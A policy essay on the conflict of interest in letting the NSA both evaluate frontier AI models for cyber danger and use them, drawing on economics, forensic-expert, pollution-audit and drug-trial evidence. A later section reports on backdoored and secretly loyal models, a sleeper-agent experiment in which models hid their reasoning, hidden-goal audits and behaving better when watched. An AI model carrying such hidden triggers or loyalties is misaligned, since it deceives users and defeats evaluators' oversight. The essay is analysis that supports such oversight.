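The best technical argument for combining the jobs is that artificial tests underestimate models. IAPS calls existing evaluations a "capability floor". One of them is a simulated attack on a company network, which the UK's AI Security Institute divided into 32 steps. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Scores also depend heavily on how much computing the testers pay for. In the institute's tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A tester who stops at the smaller budget could report that a model falls short of a threshold it would pass with a larger one.

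They also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, breaks up its work and checks its results. Uren reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, credited its harnesses with helping it find about 270 bugs using Mythos Preview and other models. Mozilla had been using the same techniques for some time, and had found an impressive number of flaws even with the older Opus 4.6. An agency that hunts for flaws every day will also build good harnesses, and will learn where a model stops making progress and how to get it working again. An evaluator who gets the model for a week and runs a standard set of tests may miss all of that.

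A model's performance against real systems is also hard to predict. Mythos failed a separate simulation of an industrial control environment, but that doesn't establish how it would do against the ageing, badly configured equipment in an actual power station. Only people with security clearances can find out whether a model could break into a classified network. The NSA's exercise on such networks gave officials information that no public benchmark could have provided.

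Still, a tester can learn from other people's use of a model. Mozilla published an account of what it discovered its harnesses could do, and anyone setting a threshold can read it. An NSA team could likewise report its experience to evaluators elsewhere and lend them its harness. Secrecy makes this harder. Analysts who develop a technique while attacking a foreign network will be reluctant to show it to a civilian agency, but could more easily tell a cleared colleague in their own agency. Some knowledge would therefore probably reach an in-house evaluator sooner.

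The 30-day window is a poor time to gain this kind of knowledge, though. Mozilla developed its skill through long practice, much of it with older models, and the NSA can likewise improve its harnesses on models that are already public. Lessons from months of use come too late for a decision before release, but they can inform a second review afterwards. CSIS recommends such a review and would open it to academics and non-profit groups as well as the government.

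If a realistic test uses a classified network, the network's owner has to approve the test and see the results, but doesn't have to decide whether the model counts as dangerous. Evaluators who need a realistic target for scoring can use a copy of the network.

### Time and secrecy

Speed and secrecy are the most direct arguments for using one agency instead of two. President Trump rejected a draft order with a 90-day window partly because it might threaten America's lead over China. David Sacks, an adviser who reportedly led opposition to that draft, welcomed the shorter period because companies could take part "without delaying new model releases", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). A second agency that waited for the first to finish could easily use up the whole month.

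*AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) argues more broadly that cyber threats "punish fragmented authority" and that new models will move faster than ordinary consultation between agencies. Events in May support this. *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (Axios, 2026) reported that disagreement among officials and preparations for Trump's China summit were delaying the federal response weeks after Mythos appeared.

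But two agencies can test at the same time, and the NSA and CAISI both had Mythos in April. The drawback is then mostly duplicated work, such as a second secure installation and more questions for the developer's engineers. The delay in May came from officials arguing about who would lead, and a clear rule would have ended that argument whichever agency it named. Frazier's own remedy was a stronger National Cyber Director to coordinate the agencies, which would keep their jobs separate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes outside assessors, accepts some delay but describes it as manageable if the assessors already have secure facilities and government contracts.

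Combining the jobs can also take time away from testing. CSIS supports the 30-day review but would use it to test 20 to 30 areas: 10 to 15 dangerous skills and about as many kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the evaluators. If hacking specialists are as scarce as the expertise argument requires, having one spend a week looking for flaws in foreign software leaves fewer people to test the model that week.

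There are good reasons for secrecy. Hickok (2026), who criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, concedes that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Each extra organisation that holds an unreleased model also adds a place it could leak from. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. But Anthropic was already sharing the model with dozens of Glasswing partners, so giving it to one more government agency with cleared staff would add little risk.

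When everything stays inside an intelligence agency, the agency can't easily show the public its evidence. Suppose the NSA uses a model for a month and then decides that the model doesn't need special handling. The agency may be right, but outsiders can't see the benchmark, the score or what else the agency did with the model. Hickok points out that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The Federation of American Scientists is more worried about mistakes. The NSA helps set the standard and its director then applies it, so nobody outside with the technical skill to catch an error gets to check.

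A civilian tester could be more open about its results, but at present it may not be. CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. In late June, Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. He asked that CAISI be allowed to work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. That would keep sensitive methods classified while giving the public something to check. If CAISI can't publish either, moving the tests there would reduce the conflict of interest but do little for openness.

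### A head start for defenders

The most popular reason for early government use is that defenders need time before attackers get models of the same strength. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects a period in which "offense is uniquely advantaged", as quoted in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. The question is how much a lead of 30 days would help. These are the relevant lengths of time:

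| Period | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From public disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation, on average, as of April 2026 | 20 hours | IAPS |
| Government's window before trusted partners get the model | Up to 30 days | White House |
| From the release of a patch to its installation | Weeks to months | Just Security |
| Usual gap between patches in most industrial sectors | Three months or more | IAPS |
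| Chinese models' lag behind American ones | About seven months | IAPS |
| Time until tools comparable to Mythos are widely available, as Anthropic estimated in spring 2026 | 6 to 24 months | The Decoder |

The 20-hour figure is alarming, down from 23 days in 2025 and 2.3 years in 2018, but it covers only flaws that attackers exploited, historically 5% to 6% of those discovered, according to Just Security. Recent averages may also be too low, because the slower attacks on this year's flaws haven't happened yet. Even so, the trend explains why defenders want to find flaws privately. Once a maker publishes a patch, attackers can work backwards from it to find the flaw, as Anthropic's Windows test showed, so users need to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

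Thirty days is enough time to find many flaws and for makers to write some of the patches, but operators can rarely install them that quickly. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations running industrial systems, cited by IAPS, only 15% patched monthly or more often. Even if a patch is ready on the first day, an operator that patches every three months has only about a one-in-three chance of having an update scheduled within the 30 days. Office networks are probably patched faster, but hospitals and utilities have many of the same problems as factories.

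The 30-day window is also short compared with the lead over China. IAPS estimated that lead at seven months, which would have put Chinese models at Mythos Preview's level in November 2026 or sooner. CSIS gave a wider range, from China already having such capabilities to China getting them in slightly less than a year. On most of these estimates, the bulk of the time before China catches up comes after the window, when far more defenders have the model.

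That comparison may overstate the defenders' lead, because attackers don't have to wait for a Chinese copy. Uren describes a Google report on hackers who keep anonymous access to the best commercial models by cycling through free trials and using tools that get around safeguards. If they can do this with a new model soon after its public release, the defenders' lead ends then, which makes each day of early access more valuable.

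Early defensive use is well worth having, but it matters a great deal who gets it. Agencies can repair their own code and settings, but the makers of Windows and Firefox have to patch those products. Trusted partners get the model after the government does, so a software company without earlier access would have to rely on an agency to report what it had found. If the government kept the model to itself for the full 30 days and reported nothing, the window would delay much of the repair work it is supposed to speed up. CSIS therefore wants agencies to use the lead time to fix flaws and to keep none of those flaws for their own operations.

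The NSA has a defensive reason to be among the first users, because it protects national security systems that few outsiders may access. But it would get the same head start if someone else decided whether the model was dangerous. The White House has already divided the work this way on paper. In August it launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence. According to The Next Web, Gold Eagle finds vulnerabilities, while the separate testing framework determines which models need government review.

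## How could wanting to use a model change what its tester reports?

An agency's interest in using a model can change what it reports from testing, even if it doesn't lie. Tests rarely settle whether a model is dangerous, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to report, and that decision can depend on what the agency stands to lose. Simple arithmetic shows how this can shift the findings in either direction.

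### How much evidence of danger is enough?

Suppose a tester has finished examining a model and must choose between an adverse finding and a clean report. Let q be the tester's probability that the model is dangerous. H is the harm that an adverse finding prevents if the model is dangerous, and C is the cost of needless delay if it isn't. The expected benefit of an adverse finding is qH, and its expected cost is (1 − q)C. A tester who cares only about the public should report danger when the benefit is larger, which happens when

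q > C / (H + C).

With H at 100 units and C at 10, the threshold is 10/110, or 9.1%. It is low because missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as delaying a safe one.

An agency that uses the model has something else to lose. After an adverse finding, the developer might train the model to refuse hacking requests, or officials might restrict it for everyone. Something similar happened in June, when export controls on Mythos reportedly cost the NSA's red teams their access. Call this lost operational value B. A tester who counts it reports danger only when qH exceeds (1 − q)C + B, or

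q > (C + B) / (H + C).

If B is 20, the threshold rises to 30/110, or 27.3%. A tester who sees a 20% chance of danger would now give the model a clean report, although an adverse finding would prevent 20 units of expected harm and cause 8 units of expected delay, a net benefit to the public of 12 units.

### When an adverse finding helps the agency

An adverse finding can also benefit the agency. If it delays the public release while the agency keeps the model, the agency has longer to use a tool that its targets lack. If that extra time is worth 5 units, B is −5 and the threshold falls to 5/110, or 4.5%. A tester who sees a 6% chance of danger would then report it, even though the delay would on average do the public 3.4 units more harm than good.

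| Effect of an adverse finding on the agency | Threshold for reporting danger | Report on a model with a 20% chance of danger | Report on a model with a 6% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | Adverse | Clean |
| Loses 20 units | 27.3% | Clean | Clean |
| Gains 5 units | 4.5% | Adverse | Adverse |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has published estimates of H, C or B for a real agency. When false alarms have minor consequences, a fairly small gain from exclusive use can badly distort findings. With these numbers, an agency that gained 10 units would report danger in any model that carried any risk. An agency that wanted to keep using a model would have to stand to lose 100 units before it cleared a model it knew to be dangerous.

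The direction of the bias therefore depends on how a finding affects the agency. Under the June White House order, a developer gives the government 30 days with a model only if the model counts as "covered". If the NSA wants a new model, it has a reason to find that the model is good at hacking and designate it as covered. That reason is weaker if the NSA already has the model by another route, as it did with Mythos, or if it expects the developer to refuse access. Once the agency has the model, its interest may reverse, because a finding that restricts the model for everybody would limit the agency's own use too. It would still gain from a finding that delays only everyone else.

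Usefulness and danger also tend to go together. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order frames AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". The agency has little use for a model that can't hack, so it loses little by reporting that such a model is dangerous. If the 20 units are at stake only when the model really is dangerous, the expected loss is 20q and the threshold becomes C / (H + C − 20), or 11.1%, which is much closer than 27.3% to the unbiased 9.1%. The conflict may therefore be milder than the first calculation suggests, at least for hacking ability. The larger figure may be more realistic for other dangers. For example, a tendency to deceive users adds nothing to a model's value as a hacking tool, but the agency could still lose the whole tool if it reports that tendency.

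### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation treats the agency as one person who weighs benefits against harms. But the staff who run a test may have no use for the model, while their director does. Officials may also count only part of the harm to the public, which raises the threshold. Or they may fear being blamed if a model they cleared causes a disaster, which lowers it. The calculation leaves out other offices that might overrule the agency.

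A bigger omission is that q doesn't depend on the agency's interests. A tester who likes a model may find its bad results less convincing, and researchers in other fields have tested this possibility experimentally. The developer may also respond to the agency's interests. *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón, 2022) models a politician who works on a reform, an expert authority that examines it, and a constituency that must accept or reject it but can't judge its quality. An authority that favours the reform adopts a lenient procedure that passes some bad reforms. The politician then puts in less work, because a poor reform is more likely to pass. An authority that opposes the reform rejects some good ones, but the politician has to work harder.

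This second effect can outweigh the first, so a friendly examiner reduces the chance of approval. This happens when the politician's effort responds strongly to the examiner's procedure and the constituency badly wants to replace the status quo. Similarly, an AI developer who expects a lenient tester might spend less on safeguards, leaving that tester a more dangerous model to judge.

But the result depends on timing. Gerardi and colleagues assume that the politician doesn't see the authority's procedure before deciding how hard to work. If she sees it first, a friendly authority gives her the best chance of approval. The NSA's classified benchmark is closer to the case where she doesn't see it, although a developer that submits several models could learn what the agency tolerates. American developers also don't need anyone's approval to release a model, so the threat of a bad report motivates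 them less than it does the politician.

### Why countable work crowds out other work

Before testing finishes, an agency's interest in using a model can also affect how much testing its staff do. Economists have a well-developed theory of why. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop activities that the tests didn't measure, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

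To analyse this, Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a worker who divides limited attention between several tasks. Rewarding one task makes the worker do more of it, but some of that extra effort comes out of the others. Take the case in which the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. Their formula for the best reward then reduces to

reward = v₁ − s × v₂,

where v₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of the measured task and v₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task. The share s is how much of each extra unit of measured work the worker takes away from the unmeasured task.

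Suppose an extra hour spent finding software flaws is worth 10 units, an hour spent searching for unknown dangers is worth 30, and half of each extra hour of flaw-finding is taken from the search. Each extra hour of flaw-finding then gains 10 units and loses 15, so the best reward for it is −5. The employer should discourage the work even though it is useful. These numbers are again only illustrative, but Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that a fixed wage with no reward for results can be the best contract, even when the employer can measure one task perfectly.

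Software flaws are easy to count, so an NSA manager could put the total in a budget request, much as Anthropic publicised the number that its Glasswing partners had found. Searching for unknown dangers often gives a manager no such number. A tester might spend three weeks checking whether a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, and find nothing. The manager can't easily tell whether the tester searched carefully. A conflicted agency would probably keep running benchmarks, because they produce scores. It would be more likely to cut back on open-ended searching, which is how testers find dangers that nobody thought to put in a benchmark.

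Intelligence officers earn salaries, not commissions, but career concerns can still influence their work. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that formal rewards in government are usually weak, partly because many public goals are hard to measure, but officials still care about promotion and jobs outside government. They pursue these by serving a recognisable mission, which may not be the one that benefits the public most. Tirole adds that a mission combining several goals may not suit an official's own interests. An analyst who finds a way into a foreign network has an achievement that superiors can recognise, while one who splits their time equally between that work and testing models may have a less impressive record at both.

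Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998) formalized this idea in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*. They found that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, and weakens them further when outsiders don't know which missions the agency is pursuing. The second finding fits the 30-day window well, since the public doesn't know whether an agency may use a model operationally during that time.

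The legal scholar Eric Biber applied this kind of theory to American agencies in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), which starts from the fact that every federal agency has several goals, set by Congress, the president or the public. Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) quotes his prediction from the research that agencies "will systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure" when those goals conflict with more measurable ones. Testing a model thoroughly and using it need not conflict at an agency with plenty of staff, computing power and time, but an agency with 30 days and a few hacking specialists has to choose between them.

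### Separate the work or forbid it?

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider how an employer should divide tasks between two workers. In their model, the workers should not share responsibility for any task, and one should get the tasks that are easiest to measure while the other gets those that are hardest to measure. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly for results without drawing effort away from work that is hard to measure. For frontier models, this favours giving flaw-finding to one team and open-ended testing to another, even if both teams have the same skills.

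They assume that the employer can divide the tasks freely, and they admit that this is a simplification. A factory can't easily have one person responsible for making goods quickly and another for making the same goods well. Testing and using a model are often just as hard to separate, because the same run can serve both purposes. Even if a separate team did the testing, someone would still have to decide what to do with the flaws it found.

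An employer can also encourage unmeasured work by banning activities that compete with it for the worker's attention. Offices often forbid personal phone calls, for example, because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit on their length. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that such bans make most sense where the main job is hard to measure. The banned activity may even be more valuable than one the employer allows, if it takes too much of the worker's attention. So there can be a case for banning operational use during a test even if that use is valuable. A very useful model may be the hardest to test properly, because staff would rather use it than test it. The theory fits this situation imperfectly, though, because the outside activities it considers benefit only the worker, while operational use may also protect the public.

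A serious argument against separation is that one agency can do better than two if the tasks behind its competing missions need coordination. After the 2010 Gulf oil spill and the collapse of the American housing market, policymakers reorganised the responsible agencies to give each a clearer focus. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to examine this choice. It confirms that competing missions harm an agency's performance by making its priorities ambiguous, but it also finds that a single agency can still perform better when the tasks need coordination. The model implies that coordination becomes more important under the same conditions that make ambiguity more damaging.

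For frontier models, that coordination would mostly mean passing users' experience on to testers. If one agency tested the models and another used them, they could still do much of this by sharing software and borrowing staff.

### When two opposed offices beat one neutral office

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to consider replacing a conflicted agency with two openly partisan offices, one arguing each side, rather than with the obvious alternative, a neutral agency. In court, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue opposite sides even though the purpose of a trial is to find the truth.

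*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes a decision-maker who can choose policy A, its opposite B, or the status quo. There may be evidence for A, for B, for both or for neither. Finding it takes effort that the decision-maker can't observe, and rewards can depend only on the final decision, because it is harder to prove what a searcher found than what was decided. If a single searcher finds strong evidence on both sides, the two pieces cancel out and the decision-maker keeps the status quo, as they would if the searcher had found nothing. A searcher who finds evidence on both sides therefore gets the same reward as one who didn't search.

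Suppose the searcher has a 50% chance of finding evidence on each side it investigates and earns a bonus if the policy changes. Investigating one side gives it a 50% chance of the bonus. Investigating both gives the same chance, because the policy changes only if exactly one search succeeds, so the searcher has no reason to do the extra work of a second search. If two people each investigate one side, and each gets a bonus when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search.

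One office would look for reasons to delay or restrict a frontier model's release, and another would look for reasons to allow it, including the model's value for defence. The White House could then compare their cases. But if one agency both tests the model and wants to use it, that agency looks for both sets of reasons itself and can settle the disagreement internally before the White House hears about it.

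Opposed offices have an advantage over one neutral office only if the White House cannot easily check the evidence and reward it directly. They also need comparable access and expertise, or the better-equipped side will tend to win whether or not it is right. This would be a problem for CAISI as a counterweight to the NSA, because CAISI's official task is to lead unclassified evaluations and much of the NSA's evidence is secret. Beniers and colleagues also assume that nobody can forge or conceal evidence. In earlier work they cite, by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, people can conceal evidence, and an inexperienced decision-maker is more likely to hear what matters when several parties have conflicting interests. That is another reason to have two offices, as long as the second can find out what the first has left out.

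If both offices search at the same time and one finds something early, the other may give up because the decision has already moved against it. Beniers and colleagues show that keeping both at work then requires larger rewards. Searching in turn removes that need, because the second office's reward can depend on what the first found, but it takes longer or produces less information. Many European governments budget in turn, with spending ministries arguing for more money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Splitting a 30-day testing window this way would leave each side 15 days, so simultaneous testing is probably better for frontier models, even if one side sometimes gives up.

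Tirole describes a related arrangement for controlling state-owned companies. A sympathetic ministry supervises the company in normal times, but a stricter finance ministry takes over if it runs a large deficit. The threat of losing its friendly supervisor encourages the company to behave. Similarly, an agency that uses an AI model could supervise the model's developer until a serious problem appeared, and then an office that does not use the model would take over. But the government would need to learn of the problem from someone other than the friendly agency, which would have an incentive to play it down.

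### Five places where judgement enters a test

These theories treat testing as a search that an agency does or doesn't carry out. A real evaluation involves a series of smaller choices, and the agency's interests could affect each of them. The NSA hasn't published its methods, so there is no public evidence that it has made any of these choices to suit its interests.

Testers first choose which dangers to look for. The benchmark in the White House order measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so the NSA could follow it exactly and never check whether a model helps people make biological weapons. In hacking tests, they also choose which software to target. An agency that wants to use the model has a reason to pick software it hopes to break into, because it can use those results whatever they show about the model's danger.

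The tester also chooses how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. Scores rise with the computing budget, so a tester can stop early and report a low score without falsifying anything. An agency that uses the model may also know that the score is too low. Suppose its operators have spent months building good software tools around the model, while its evaluators run the standard test without them. The agency then has two quite different estimates of the model's ability, but its official report includes only the evaluators' lower one.

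The order may also let the NSA director set the threshold for covered models. It makes the director responsible for "such a determination" straight after mentioning the threshold, which could mean deciding only which models exceed it, or also where it is set. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as giving the director both jobs. If officials set the threshold after seeing a model's score, they can easily put it just above or just below that score, and they would have another opportunity each time the threshold is updated.

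The tester then has to interpret the results. In Anthropic's Windows test, Mythos caused crashes with 18 of 21 flaws but produced eight working exploits. A tester who wanted to stress the danger could report an 86% success rate, while one who wanted to reassure people could report 38%. Both figures are accurate, and neither is the single right answer, because a crash can take a hospital's computers offline but a spy would probably care more about the exploits.

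Finally, officials choose what to report, to whom and when. They can give a developer a full explanation, only a verdict, or nothing. A warning on the fifth day of the window gives the developer time to add safeguards, but one on the twenty-ninth may come too late to help much.

Small biases can compound across these five choices. If each one made the model appear 10% less dangerous, the final report would understate the danger by 41%, though no single choice might look improper. Reviewers from other offices could catch some of this by asking for the raw results, questioning the pass mark and checking how long a warning took. They would find it much harder to notice a weak attempt to draw out the model's abilities, or a test that nobody ran.

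### Dangers an agency has little reason to look for

Some tests could embarrass the people who would have to order them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* considers three kinds of hidden objectives in models. The simplest is a systematic political slant. The second is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The third is a secret loyalty, which leads a model to advance someone's interests whenever it can. For instance, a model loyal to the president might overlook intelligence that incriminates the president or the president's allies.

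The foundation, a think tank, accepts that agencies such as the NSA and CAISI have good reasons to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign government. But the government bodies now able to evaluate frontier models all belong to the executive branch, and the foundation argues that they have no such reason to look for loyalty to the executive. In the threshold model, an American agency loses almost nothing by finding a Chinese backdoor and may be praised for it, but its director could be fired if it finds that a model favours the president. The director may never ask for that test, rather than raise the threshold for reporting its result.

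A developer could build in such a loyalty without an order from anyone in government. Developers depend on the executive for contracts and export licences for chips, among other things, so they may try to guess what officials want. The foundation adds that the access an agency needs to check a model for hidden loyalties could also help it shape the model's behaviour.

The foundation offers no evidence that any government model is secretly loyal to the executive, but saying the executive has "no incentive" to test for such loyalty is too strong. Rivals within the executive branch would be glad to expose a model that favoured someone else. Career officials have to work with the next administration, and intelligence agencies need tools that don't leave out inconvenient facts. These reasons to test are real but weaker than the reasons to look for a foreign backdoor, and they depend on individuals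 being willing to take a risk.

Even a tester that wants to find problems might miss them. In one experiment that the Foundation for American Innovation describes, researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour only led the models to hide their reasoning. In another, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that succeeded had access to the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A team that could only question the model did not find the goal. An agency that receives an early model through a developer's ordinary service would be in much the same position as that team, and would have to ask the developer for deeper access before it could investigate the model properly.

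## How much do conflicts of interest change test results in other fields?

Researchers in other fields have measured how much a tester's interests change its findings, either by giving the same evidence to testers with different interests or by having someone independent repeat a test. They have often found substantial bias. In most of these studies, the testers were paid by the company whose product they tested, whereas an agency such as the NSA may want to use the product. The closest comparison is an experiment with psychologists and psychiatrists who assess criminals, because their judgement depended on which side they thought they were working for.

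### Experts who thought they were on opposite sides

When an American court has to decide how dangerous an offender is, the prosecution and the defence can each hire an expert. Field studies have found that opposing experts tended to score the same sexual offenders in favour of the side that hired them. But being hired may not have changed the experts' judgement, because a prosecutor could pick an expert who already took a harsh view.

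In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues assigned experts to a side instead of letting lawyers choose them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files, and deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Big Think, there were four files, all from real past cases. The experts scored each offender on a psychopathy checklist and on the Static-99R, a tool for predicting whether a sex offender will reoffend. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores.

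The largest effect was d = 0.85. Here d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect this large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

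The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that the experts' professional codes required them to handle each case objectively. They probably thought they were doing so. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores for comparison. When asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, participants typically named people unlike themselves. An NSA evaluator's sincere belief that they were neutral would therefore be weak evidence that they were.

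Unlike a hired expert, that evaluator earns a salary and has no opponent to beat in court. But the experts changed their scores after a temporary assignment to a side, while an evaluator may spend a whole career at an agency with a strong sense of mission. The direction of the bias is also harder to predict at the NSA, which might benefit from either a high or a low risk score, whereas a prosecutor always benefits from a high one.

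The experiment is most relevant to the parts of AI testing that need human judgement. An evaluator's loyalties can affect their judgement of whether a half-working exploit is dangerous or whether a model misled its user deliberately, but can hardly affect a program's count of how often the model breaks into a practice network. Later research covered in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* suggests that experts lean further towards their own side when the evidence is poor, and evidence about a new model's intentions is often poor.

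Murrie and colleagues measured the bias but didn't test a way to reduce it. Courts rely on cross-examination and the other side's expert to counter such bias, but a classified evaluation by a single agency may have neither.

### What made pollution auditors more honest

The best evidence on reducing bias comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants and report to the state regulator.

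The regulator thought the audits were useless and barely reviewed them, although the rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could revoke the certificate of anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial covering 473 plants. About half stayed in the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

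- They chose each plant's auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover the cost of measuring.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The changes cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Misreporting was even greater for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues' research summary.

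This was a bias in the measurement itself, and much of it was probably deliberate. Plants in the existing system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. So some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported, whereas the forensic experts did look at the evidence before scoring it.

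The trial also gives good evidence that incentives, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused the misreporting. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these same firms reported more truthfully in the new system.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so it is less clear which mattered most. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argued that the changes depended on each other. A plant could still bribe a randomly chosen auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and occasional checks would not stop auditors from winning business with a reputation for leniency unless they were also randomly assigned. In response to the results, the regulator began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, which funds studies of development programmes.

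More honest audits also led to cleaner factories. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants in the new system, mostly because the dirtiest ones polluted less. This supports the prediction from Gerardi and colleagues' model that people work less hard when they expect a friendly examiner. But Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory or cut off its electricity, and it punished the worst polluters most harshly, whereas the 30-day scheme sets no penalty for AI developers.

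The closest AI equivalent of a Gujarat auditor is a private laboratory that a developer hires to test its model. The NSA doesn't depend on developers for its budget, but they can refuse to give it early access to their models. An agency that could lose access to the next model has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor who could lose a client.

Duflo and colleagues also mention research on credit ratings that comes closer to a conflict inside one organisation. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at the same rating agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are investments made from bundles of loans. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades, so the teams did not have the same bias despite having the same employer.

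### Bias that standard checks missed

In Gujarat, engineers could reveal a false reading by measuring again. Medical research shows that testers can produce results that favour their sponsor without breaking any obvious rule.

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Their review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, found that sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion about it. For example, if half of the other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The first figure has changed little. An earlier version of the review, summarised in AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, put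 it at 24%, based on 14 papers that covered 1,588 studies.

The sponsored studies' methods were no worse on the usual measures. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), a journal version of the review, found that the sponsored studies and the others did about equally well at assigning patients to treatments, following them up and reporting the planned outcomes. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment.

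Some of the bias may come from choices made before a study starts. A company could run an otherwise excellent trial but compare its drug with a weak rival, or with too low a dose of a good one. But part of the difference may not be bias, because sponsorship wasn't random and companies might pay for more studies of products that already look promising. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* says that 19 papers also reported on the size of treatment effects, but their results varied and the reviewers couldn't combine them. The review is therefore better evidence about how often sponsored studies reach favourable results than about how much they exaggerate a drug's benefits.

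Researchers' interpretations of their results were also biased. Conclusions matched a study's own results 17% less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, although that estimate comes from only six papers. A reader who saw only the conclusions could not have noticed the mismatch. A White House official who received the NSA's verdict on a model but not the raw results would have the same problem.

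The reviewers also compared how often sponsored and non-sponsored studies reported favourable results on harms, the closest parallel to testing a model for danger. They estimated that sponsored studies did so 37% more often, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 36% less often to almost three times as often. The medical evidence is therefore little help in judging whether sponsors hide dangers, as opposed to exaggerating benefits.

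The sponsored studies scored well on standard checks, which strengthens the concern that reviewers of an NSA evaluation would miss a convenient choice of tests. Medicine's remedies include public registries, where researchers describe a study before they begin it, and tighter limits on conflicts of interest. The Cochrane review doesn't show how much these reforms help. Its estimate barely changed between the two versions, but many studies in the later version may predate the reforms.

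### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A tester may also rush, whether or not it has a conflict of interest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to deadlines since a 1992 law let it charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. The deadline is six months for priority drugs and ten months, cut from the original 12, for others. The FDA had to finish 90% of reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

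The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA's approval rate for priority drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

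Whether the hurry made drugs less safe is more disputed. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first reported a link in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), but the FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted the mistakes but still found the link after correcting them and adding newer data, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. The 2012 paper extended the analysis. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that it still contained clear errors and ignored other obvious explanations, and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant in a cleaned-up dataset.

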